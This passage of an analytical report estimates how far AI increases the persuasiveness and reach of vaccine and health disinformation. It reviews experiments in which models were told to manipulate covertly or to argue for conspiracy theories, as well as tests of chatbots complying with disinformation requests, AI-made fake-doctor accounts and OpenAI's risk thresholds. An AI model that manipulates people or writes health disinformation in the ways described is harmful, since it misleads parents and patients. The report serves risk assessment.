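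Neither study compared the models with campaign advertisements in the same experiment, so neither shows how persuasive AI is relative to ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made that comparison in August 2025. Some participants talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, which argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others watched a human advocate make the case in a 30-to-60-second video. Compared with an unrelated video, the conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the human video by 13.5, so the conversations had about 1.5 times the effect.

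The same models lowered support for a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault had blanked out the human video on that issue, so the researchers used an estimate of its effect from their earlier study. The ratio of the models' effect to the video's is 1.4 with the original estimate of 9.7 points, and 2.3 with the estimate of 5.9 points adjusted for differences between the two samples.

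These ratios combine the effect of AI with the effect of a longer, more interactive format. The models wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, far more than anyone can say in a video of under a minute. A human volunteer who answered each participant at similar length might have done as well. In the researchers' earlier study, an older Claude model was no more persuasive than humans.

The results also varied with the instructions. In Hackenburg's experiments, telling a model to rely on information increased its effect by 2.26 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues used the same instruction, it made little difference on average but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. An assessor therefore can't assume that a technique that made one model more persuasive will work with another.

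### Google DeepMind's test of health advice

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave each person a task about public policy, finance or health.

The 3,189 people in the health task believed they were trying out a new health platform. They chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two food supplements, one described as more effective and the other as less risky. Both supplements were fictitious. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

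- Some chatted with Gemini after the researchers had told it to promote one supplement covertly and to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.
- Some chatted with Gemini after the researchers had given it the same covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The rest turned over static cards with three good reviews of the promoted supplement and three bad reviews of the other.

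Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants marked their preference again. They could also ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement they had chosen.

| Health outcome | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Static cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
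| Did not oppose it at first and became much more favourable | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up money for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The manipulative version of Gemini persuaded significantly more people to switch than the cards did. The version given only the goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. It also had a lower rate of switching, but that difference could have been due to chance. Neither version significantly changed what people did.

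AI did much better in the other two domains. In finance, 65% of people switched to the promoted investment after talking to the manipulative version and 62% after talking to the other version, compared with 35% after reading cards. In public policy, the figures were about 49%, 46% and 31%.

AI had its smallest advantage in health, partly because the health cards worked so well. The manipulative version persuaded a larger share of people to switch in health than in public policy. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. Anti-vaccine campaigns also rely heavily on personal stories, so the health cards may be the most realistic comparison of the three.

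Safety training may also have made the model less persuasive. Participants in the health task found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other tasks did. When Gemini was given only the goal, they rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in public policy. The researchers suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it keep closely to the information in its instructions, but they did not test this. If they are right, the model would be more persuasive for anyone who got round the safeguards.

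These percentages are hard to turn into a multiplier because every group received one-sided information, and some people would probably have marked a different preference the second time without any persuasion. If none would have, the manipulative version was 1.2 times as effective as the cards at making people switch. If a fifth would have, it was 1.3 times as effective. The version with only the goal was 0.9 times as effective as the cards under the first assumption and 0.8 times under the second.

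The results are even harder to apply to vaccines because the supplements were invented. Participants had never heard of the products, had no doctor's advice about them and were not deciding for a child, so their preferences were probably easier to change than a parent's view of MMR. They also chose between two products with different drawbacks, so a person who switched had not necessarily come to believe anything false.

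Participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and the US to consult the adviser or pay for the trial, although fewer of them strengthened their initial preference. An estimate from American volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to a campaign's effect in another country, and changes in belief may not reliably predict changes in behaviour.

The researchers also counted manipulative techniques in the public policy conversations. Gemini used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, yet the two versions were about equally successful in that domain. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that cast doubt on institutions or other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases does not measure how many people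 a model persuades.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only a model that talks to people directly, not AI as a tool for producing campaign material, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of an article that a person generates with Gemini and posts online.

### The HPV vaccination trial

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real vaccination decision. In March and April 2025, the researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose child had not had the HPV vaccine or might not have had it. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

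The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. Two groups talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style to one group and kept to three sentences per message with the other. A third group spent at least three minutes reading their own government's information about the vaccine, and the fourth received nothing. For each of the first three groups, the table shows how much higher parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating was than in the fourth group, after adjusting for their starting likelihood.

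| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health materials | 13.5 points | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 points | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 points | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

At 45 days, only the public health materials still had a significant effect. That doesn't establish that they worked better than the chatbots in the long run, because the gap between the materials and the usual-style chatbot was 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about four points. But the trial provides no evidence that conversation with GPT-4o was more persuasive than a good page of text.

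Uneven dropout may have made the chatbots look slightly more effective than they were. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents started the session but did not answer the final question about intention, compared with 20 in the other two groups. If some left because the conversation annoyed them, the parents who remained were a more receptive group.

No message significantly increased parent-reported vaccination. However, only 82 parents said their child had received the vaccine by 45 days, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Many parents would also have needed longer than 45 days to get an appointment. The odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the usual-style chatbot as with no message, with an uncertainty range of 0.89 to 3.31.

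Sehgal and colleagues describe two other HPV trials with more favourable results for chatbots. In an American trial, a chatbot using GPT-4 raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than an official brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and reported their intentions in the same session. In a trial in Chinese schools, parents who could consult a chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or get the vaccine for their child than parents who received nothing. This shows that AI can influence vaccination, but not that it does so better than a nurse or a leaflet.

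### Do results for true messages apply to false ones?

The HPV chatbots gave accurate information that supported vaccination. A campaigner who wanted to discourage vaccination would need a model that will mislead people and can do so convincingly. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

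With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. These effects did not differ significantly in size. A version with nearly all its safeguards removed produced similar results, so GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards offered little protection.

The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. But accurate claims could still mislead. In the earlier conversations, which lacked this instruction, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter with the most accurate claims. The model apparently selected suggestive facts and left out context. A technically accurate headline can make a vaccine look dangerous in the same way.

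In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory by 23.2 points when promoting it, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Such refusals could prevent a lot of misuse if every capable model behaved this way, but a campaigner can use any model that complies.

These results suggest that a false message can persuade an undecided person about as well as a true one. They are less informative about parents who already intend to vaccinate, because the experiments excluded people with firm views. The experiments also had no human persuader to compare with the models, so the results alone can't provide a multiplier.

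False messages have some disadvantages that the immediate change in belief doesn't measure. After the first experiment, a second conversation in which AI corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Participants were also reluctant to spread what they had learned. After models had argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After models had argued for one, that proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A parent who talks to a doctor before the appointment might get a similar correction, but many parents will never get one.

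On the other hand, discouraging vaccination may be easier than promoting it, because a reluctant parent who is persuaded to accept the HPV vaccine still has to book and keep an appointment, while a willing parent who becomes worried can do nothing. The lack of a clear effect on vaccination in the HPV trial therefore doesn't show that an anti-vaccine chatbot would be harmless. Doing nothing is harder in places where health services send repeated reminders or schools require the vaccine.

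### Persuasion in ordinary use

Another limitation of experiments on conversation is that researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

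Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view, which shifted opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people assigned to the covert version never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added features to the platform to encourage conversations about it. Even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion.

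Parents may ask a chatbot about vaccines more readily than voters ask about basic income, especially just before an appointment. But an outside campaigner can't rewrite a popular chatbot's instructions, so they would have to attract parents to their own chatbot or run AI accounts that reply to parents on social media. An assessor should therefore apply an estimate from live conversations only to the people who would have such a conversation.

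### Choosing a multiplier

The results come from several generations of models and from very different comparisons.

| Experiment | Models | Compared with | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 | Human persuaders | About 1.1 |
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o | Government health materials | 0.6 to 0.9 straight afterwards, 0.5 to 0.6 after 45 days |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 | Human campaign videos | 1.4 to 2.3 |
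| Akbulut and colleagues, health task | Gemini 3 Pro | Static cards | 0.8 to 1.3 for switching |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | GPT-5.2 | One tailored AI message | About 1.3 |

Models have become more persuasive in conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised conspiracy belief 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as standard GPT-4o did, although the experiments used separate samples. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.82 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2. The older results in the table therefore probably understate what a willing model can do now.

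There is less reason to expect a similar increase for articles and posts. Readers spend the same few seconds on a headline whether a person or an AI wrote it, and an earlier study by Hackenburg's team reported that larger models gave diminishing gains in persuasion when each person saw a single political message. Newer models may still be better at finding material that suits a particular audience.

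An assessor could reasonably use these values:

| Use of AI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and posts | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Live conversation, compared with one human-made message | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Some experiments found ratios below 1, but the low value is 1 in both rows because a campaigner can discard a weak draft or use ordinary text instead of a chatbot. For articles, the central value comes from the pooled comparison with human persuaders, and the high value allows for newer models and for campaigners who write poorly. For conversation, the central value is a compromise between the HPV trial and the political experiments. The high value is twice the ratio of 1.5 from the immigration experiment, and the doubling roughly matches the largest improvement over GPT-4o.

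For example, if a million parents see human-made skeptical content for several months and each becomes 0.2 points less likely to vaccinate, 2,000 vaccinations are lost. If AI wrote the content and it reached the same parents, 200 more would be lost under the central multiplier for articles and 1,000 more under the high one. The multiplier for conversation doesn't apply here because it compares one conversation with one message, not with months of exposure.

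Both sets of values rest on the assumption that once AI-made and human-made messages have changed someone's mind, they lead to missed vaccinations at the same rate. The experiments give conflicting evidence on how long the effects of AI persuasion last. In the HPV trial, about 31% of the usual-style chatbot's initial effect on intention remained after 45 days, compared with 44% for the public health materials, though the difference could be due to chance. When Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If the vaccination is months away, an assessor should use a value nearer the low end.

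## Estimating what AI adds to the supply and reach of false claims

AI can also change how many people see a false claim, which is the first factor in the formula. Discussions often merge three quantities: how much false content people can make, how much of it they post, and how many people see it who would not otherwise have seen a similar claim. The formula uses only the third, which may barely change even when the other two grow enormously.

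Suppose a group uses AI to write anti-vaccine articles for one region. In this invented example, the articles reach 40,000 parents, but 30,000 of them would have seen similar claims elsewhere that month.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles the group can write in a month | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| Articles it posts | 10 | 500 | 50 times |
| Parents in the region who see such claims from any source | 100,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 times |

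An assessor can express the change in the last row as a multiplier:

**Exposure multiplier = people exposed with AI ÷ people exposed without AI**

### Tests of what chatbots will write

Most tests of AI and health disinformation measure whether AI models produce it. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six public chatbots, each given 30 plain requests for disinformation between 27 and 30 November 2025. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that sunscreen causes cancer. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact with no correction or disclaimer. A similar test by other researchers in 2023 allows a rough comparison.

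| Chatbot | Plain requests in 2023 | Disinformation in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Complied with some | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (then called Bard) | Complied with some | 0 of 30 |
| Claude | Refused all | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot | Refused all at first | 14 of 30 |
| Meta's Llama models | Complied with some | 14 of 30 |
| Grok | Not tested | 19 of 30 |

Safeguards can weaken as well as improve. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that Copilot refused every plain request at the start of the 2023 test but no longer did so 12 weeks later. In 2025 Copilot ran on GPT-5 and ChatGPT on GPT-5.1, so the gap between them may come more from each company's settings than from the models. The samples are also small, and a chatbot that complied with one request in ten would still have about a 4% chance of refusing 30 in a row.

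In the newest test, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (November 2026), seven models complied with 126 of 350 plain requests for medical disinformation, or 36%. When the testers persisted, even the most resistant model complied in 35 of 50 cases. But the models included DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of GPT-4o, which were all old by the time the results came out, so the study is a poor guide to how the leading companies' current models will behave.

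The six chatbots in the 2025 test produced disinformation in 26% of cases overall, but a campaigner can choose which chatbot to use and needs only one capable model that complies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people running deceptive campaigns may use different models at different stages. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user also asked for edits to status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so the refusal affected only one request within an effort that was already under way.

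If every model refused, the campaign's organizers could also write the article by hand. The refusals would add an afternoon's work, and readers would see much the same claim. Refusals would hinder the organizers more if they needed 500 articles in six languages.

These tests also miss misleading headlines that are technically accurate, because the reviewers counted only false claims stated as fact. And the tests cover only text written by chatbots, while much of the AI-made deception that people post is pictures and video.

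### What British fact-checkers found

The Full Fact and University of Westminster study gives some idea of what people post. Its 112 items, which circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, were 66 videos and 46 still images. Only two featured text from a chatbot.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues considered whether enough people believed each claim and could act on it, whether acting on it would have serious consequences, and whether earlier research had linked similar claims to similar harm. Of the 112 items, 46 passed this test of potential for specific harm.

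The team judged belief partly from how people responded online. More than 1.8 million people viewed a fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, but it failed the test because the responses were overwhelmingly sceptical. Relying on responses is reasonable when no better evidence is available, though people who comment may be more sceptical than people who only watch. Passing the test shows only that the conditions for harm were present, as the team did not try to establish whether anyone had been harmed.

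The researchers' example of direct harm among the ten health items is a video in which a real public health expert appeared to recommend supplements for the menopause. They worry that viewers might take something useless or harmful, or stop a treatment that works.

It is often unclear whether AI was involved. Full Fact was certain of it in 33 of the 112 cases and used words like "almost certainly" in another 13. In the rest, it called AI involvement likely or possible, or did not assess it. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes two videos of supposed doctors selling weight-loss patches. One contained Google's invisible watermark for AI-made images. The other did not, although a misspelled clinic sign in it pointed to AI.

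View counts did not reliably indicate an item's potential for harm or how much attention its claim would get. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential to cause specific harm. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to another party drew only about 2,000 views, yet the claim came up in the media and at Prime Minister's Questions.

Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks during the study, compared with 8% a year earlier. If the number of other false claims had stayed the same, that change would mean about 21% more false claims. But Full Fact is a charity with limited staff, and the AI share of its checks could have tripled because AI fakes replaced older kinds of fake or because staff became more interested in them. The sample also leans towards prominent claims and towards the platforms of Meta, which funds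 some of the checking. The study has no matching set of human-made falsehoods, so it can't show whether AI made the claims more harmful.

### The argument that demand limits misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the common fear of AI flooding the internet with falsehoods was overblown. They reasoned that more supply leads to more consumption only if people want misinformation they can't find or if misinformation is scarce. Neither seems to be true. False stories are already plentiful and free, and most people read few of them. The small group who read many tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they already have more material than they can use. One false story can also substitute for another if both support the same general view.

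Attention is also limited, so people will not read twice as many posts just because twice as many exist, and each AI-made post has to take readers from something else. Simon and his two colleagues concluded that the hard part of misleading people was reaching them, and that AI did little to make this easier. Two of the three, Simon and Altay (2025), later reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They found that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

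The 2023 paper acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. In a language with few speakers, anti-vaccine material may be scarce, and a model that translates a thousand articles could fill an unmet demand. The paper also sets aside chatbots that pose as people and befriend their targets, which it calls "entirely speculative". That was fair in 2023, but automated personas are now common.

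DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, take the opposing view, arguing that AI lets commercial sellers and hostile states produce tailored health claims at almost no cost, and that groups of automated accounts can make one claim look like the shared opinion of many independent people. They also report that platforms have withdrawn much of the data researchers once used to measure exposure. If so, nobody can be confident that exposure has stayed low, but the missing data are not evidence that it has risen. The paper gives no estimate of how much AI has added.

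The argument that limited demand restrains misinformation is weakest where people are looking for something else. A person with sore knees who searches for health tips wants relief, and will watch a false video as readily as a true one if it comes up first. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that people seldom ask to be misinformed, but they do want information that is useful and easy to get, and deceptive sources can supply it without having to be accurate. The audience for health advice is also far larger than the audience for conspiracy theories, so limited demand for misinformation does little to hinder a supplement seller who makes false claims.

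Making more videos can also make it easier to reach people on platforms that recommend videos from unknown accounts. Nobody can predict which video will spread. If one in a thousand does, someone who makes ten videos will probably never have a hit, while someone who makes 10,000 can expect about ten. This advantage shrinks as rivals also make more videos, because they all compete for the same viewing time.

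### What happened when Facebook removed anti-vaccine posts

No experiment has shown what happens to consumption when the supply of false vaccine claims suddenly rises. Facebook provided a test of reducing the supply when it began removing vaccine misinformation as the COVID-19 vaccines arrived. For *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) collected about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups between November 2019 and February 2022. They projected the earlier trends forward and compared the projections with what happened under the new policy.

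| | Anti-vaccine posts | Engagement, such as likes and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, where only administrators post | 51% fewer | 37% lower on average, but repeatedly back to the projected level |
| Groups, where any member can post | 63% fewer | 52% higher on average |

The published version of *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* reports no decrease in overall engagement with anti-vaccine content. Broniatowski and colleagues think committed users sought out the content that remained. Page administrators helped them by linking to one another's pages, so followers who lost one page could find another.

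The 52% rise in group engagement is not good evidence that the removals backfired. Engagement in pro-vaccine groups also rose by an average of 52%, probably because vaccines were in the news every day in 2021. The projection was based mostly on the months before the vaccines existed, so it could not have anticipated that interest. Engagement also doesn't measure exposure. Many people may see a post without reacting to it, and they may be the undecided parents an assessor cares about.

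Still, the study suggests that consumption responds weakly to supply. If adding posts raised engagement at the same rate that removing them lowered it on pages, doubling the number of posts would raise engagement by a little over half. The true response is probably smaller, because people who lost a page could move to a group. If the overall result is a better guide, doubling the supply would barely change engagement. Both calculations assume that adding posts has an equal and opposite effect to removing them, which is doubtful. Facebook removed posts from communities that already opposed vaccines, but new AI-made posts can reach people who have never joined such a community.

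### Fake doctors and automated health accounts

Commercial sellers have found large audiences for AI-made health content. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes videos that altered footage of a conference talk by David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health in Liverpool, so that he appeared to discuss the menopause and recommend a probiotic. One of the videos had more than 365,000 views. TikTok first told his university that the video broke no rules, and removed it only after Full Fact asked about it in late September, about six weeks after he learned of it. Many accounts that post such videos link to an online supplements shop that pays commission on sales. The company says it has no connection with the accounts.

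Several investigations in 2026 found the same business on a larger scale:

| Platform | What investigators found | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 232 accounts posting AI-made health content in English and Spanish | 81.5 million followers |
| Instagram | 25 verified accounts with invented health advisers | More than 5 million followers and 389 million views |
| TikTok | 40% of top health videos made with AI | Average of 2.5 million views for the most popular AI health videos |
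| YouTube in South Korea | 42 of the 100 most viewed videos on older people's health made with AI | Not reported |

*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, is the source of the Facebook figures. It found posts claiming that fruit can starve a cancer and that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 cause "turbo cancers". The follower total counts people more than once if they follow several of the accounts, and many followers will never see a given post.

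According to *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, the same organisation identified the Instagram accounts, which earn commission on supplements sold through Amazon. The report also describes three invented advisers, one of whom recommends putting sliced onion on the feet. Spanish public television's fact-checkers found that two of the three had websites selling the same €12.99 e-book, and that different sites used the same email address. One operator may well have created all three. AI makes this easier because a person who once had to appear on camera can now run several invented healers.

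The TikTok figures are from Hallam, a marketing agency that examined 1,198 videos on health and other subjects. IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Guardian*'s report, says the share of videos made with AI's help reached 84% for searches such as "health tips". TikTok objects that the agency has commercial interests and that the results don't reflect what users see. The objection has some merit, because Hallam looked at the 50 most popular results for each search term, whereas most people watch whatever the app recommends.

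The Korean figures are useful because they cover the videos that people watched most. In 김's *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* (2026), a report for a Korean news site, 24 of the 100 videos posted in April 2026 impersonated doctors or other experts, while only six featured real ones. After a member of parliament raised the matter, Google reviewed the videos, closed ten channels and deleted 31 videos.

These numbers count AI-made health content, whether true or false, and most of the examples concern home remedies and supplements. A video about ginger for sore knees doesn't deter anyone from getting vaccinated. We also can't tell from these numbers what people would have watched without AI. Quack remedies were popular online long before AI, and a viewer who now learns about onions from an invented healer might have learned about them from a real one. But AI-made videos took 42 of the top 100 places, so reaching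 an audience must be easier than the sceptics supposed in 2023.

### Influence operations

The covert political campaigns that OpenAI has described in 2026 seem to have had much less success. In one campaign linked to China, people tried to stir up American anger about data centres and energy prices, but OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts with invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, whose operators used ChatGPT to write posts and to produce code for logging in and managing replies on several platforms. In August the company banned accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

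None of these campaigns was about health. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and it has reasons to publicise the ones it stopped early. Its reports would not include a campaign that used another company's model to write its posts, or one that spread widely without anyone noticing.

The supplement sellers also had cheap content and false identities, but they offered something that people were already searching for and could earn money from each new viewer. An anti-vaccine campaign could copy them by building a following with harmless tips and adding vaccine claims later. The Facebook accounts that mixed cancer diets with stories about mRNA vaccines show that the same pages can carry both health advice and vaccine claims, whatever their owners intended.

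### False answers from ordinary chatbots

People can also get false health claims from a chatbot that nobody has misused. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also describes a study that found dangerous errors in four leading chatbots, such as advice to give infants water. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

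With so many users, even a very low error rate could cause a lot of harm. If each of those 230 million people asked one question a week and one answer in 100,000 led to an injury, there would be 2,300 injuries a week, though that rate is invented for illustration. Chatbots could still do more good than harm, because the same people might otherwise have relied on a worse website or nothing at all. Chatbots also correct false beliefs, and in the HPV trial GPT-4o raised parents' intention to vaccinate.

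An assessor should estimate the harm from chatbots' false answers to ordinary questions separately from the harm from misuse. False answers can mislead people without anyone intending it, so a threat model that begins with a malicious actor leaves this harm out. Tests of whether a model refuses to write disinformation also miss it, so assessors need to test the accuracy of ordinary answers. The two kinds of harm overlap if someone publishes false claims in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. This is misuse, but the people it misleads may never visit the site where the claims were published.

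### Choosing an exposure multiplier

The share of false content that AI produces can be turned into a multiplier, given an assumption about what people would have seen without it:

**Exposure multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share of exposure × part of that exposure that is additional)**

For example, if AI-made content accounts for 40% of exposure and a quarter of that is additional, then 10% of all exposure would not have happened without AI. The multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If all the AI-made exposure were additional, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, which is the highest possible value for a 40% share.

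| Measure | AI's share | Multiplier if all of it were additional |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's checks | 24% | 1.3 |
| Top TikTok health videos | 40% | 1.7 |
| Most viewed Korean videos on older people's health | 42% | 1.7 |
| TikTok searches such as "health tips" | 84% | 6.3 |

These four figures count items rather than viewers, and three of them include accurate health advice, so none measures exposure to false vaccine claims. Nobody has measured how much exposure AI adds either, so we have to rely on judgement. The evidence from Facebook suggests that the addition is small among people who seek out anti-vaccine content. It may be large among people who were only looking for health tips.

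| | AI's share of exposure | Part that is additional | Exposure multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None | 1.0 |
| Central | One third | Half | 1.2 |
| High | Two thirds | Three quarters | 2.0 |

The low value follows from the strongest version of the demand argument. The central share lies between the figures for fact checks and for popular health videos. The high value allows for AI's share to keep growing, and for places where false claims were scarce until a model could translate them. The 84% figure is a poor basis for any of these values because it comes from a few search terms and includes videos people made with some help from AI.

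If a million parents would see false or misleading vaccine claims without AI, the central value adds another 200,000 parents. Many of those 200,000 would see only a post or two, so an assessor shouldn't assume that each becomes 0.2 points less likely to vaccinate, which is the value for months of exposure. The formula's first factor is a number of people, so it doesn't include extra posts shown to parents who already see such claims every day.

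The multiplier also measures the combined effect of all AI systems. Withholding one model would prevent only the exposure that campaigners could not achieve with another, so a single model's multiplier is closer to 1 when similar models are available. If a group could not have run its campaign without AI, it has no earlier audience to multiply. The assessor should instead estimate how many people the campaign would reach who would not otherwise have seen such claims.

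## How AI safety frameworks and tests now judge this risk

With these multipliers, an assessor can estimate how many extra illnesses and deaths AI would cause. Whether that harm counts as severe or catastrophic depends on the severity threshold set in a company's safety framework or a law. In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The thresholds vary widely, and OpenAI has published one of more than 50 deaths and another of thousands.

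### Persuasion in OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The persuasion category covered both written content and live conversation. A model's rating depended on the level of human persuasiveness it could match at almost no cost.

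| Risk level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source |
| High | A person who can change the direction of a whole country |
| Critical | Persuasion that gets almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI committed to release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards. In the experiments described earlier, AI-written messages persuaded people about as well as human-written ones, which would put a model that writes false vaccine articles at medium. OpenAI could therefore have released it even under the 2023 rules. The ratings also did not depend on reach, so a model that doubled the audience for a false claim would have scored no higher.

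The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. Since April 2025, the company has tracked a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria but did not say which ones they fail. Vaccine disinformation would be a poor fit for at least two of the five.

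| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | AI-written vaccine disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | Probably meets it, through lost vaccinations and outbreaks |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, because tests measure beliefs and intentions |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage on the scale above | Possible in a pandemic; 2,000 measles deaths would take about 5 million lost vaccinations in a rich country |
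| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Mostly fails, since vaccine scares are old, but the low cost is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm with no feasible remedy | Mostly fails, since parents can vaccinate later, but deaths are permanent |

The 5 million figure is based on the earlier central value of one death per 2,500 permanently lost vaccinations. It is more than the number of children born in the United States in a year.

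OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would rely on instead: its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework describes the relevant part of the Model Spec as a ban on manipulating political views. A group that tells parents the MMR vaccine causes autism may have no candidate or bill to promote, so the political rules could easily fail to cover it, though OpenAI could still find it through its investigations.

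### Reactions to the removal

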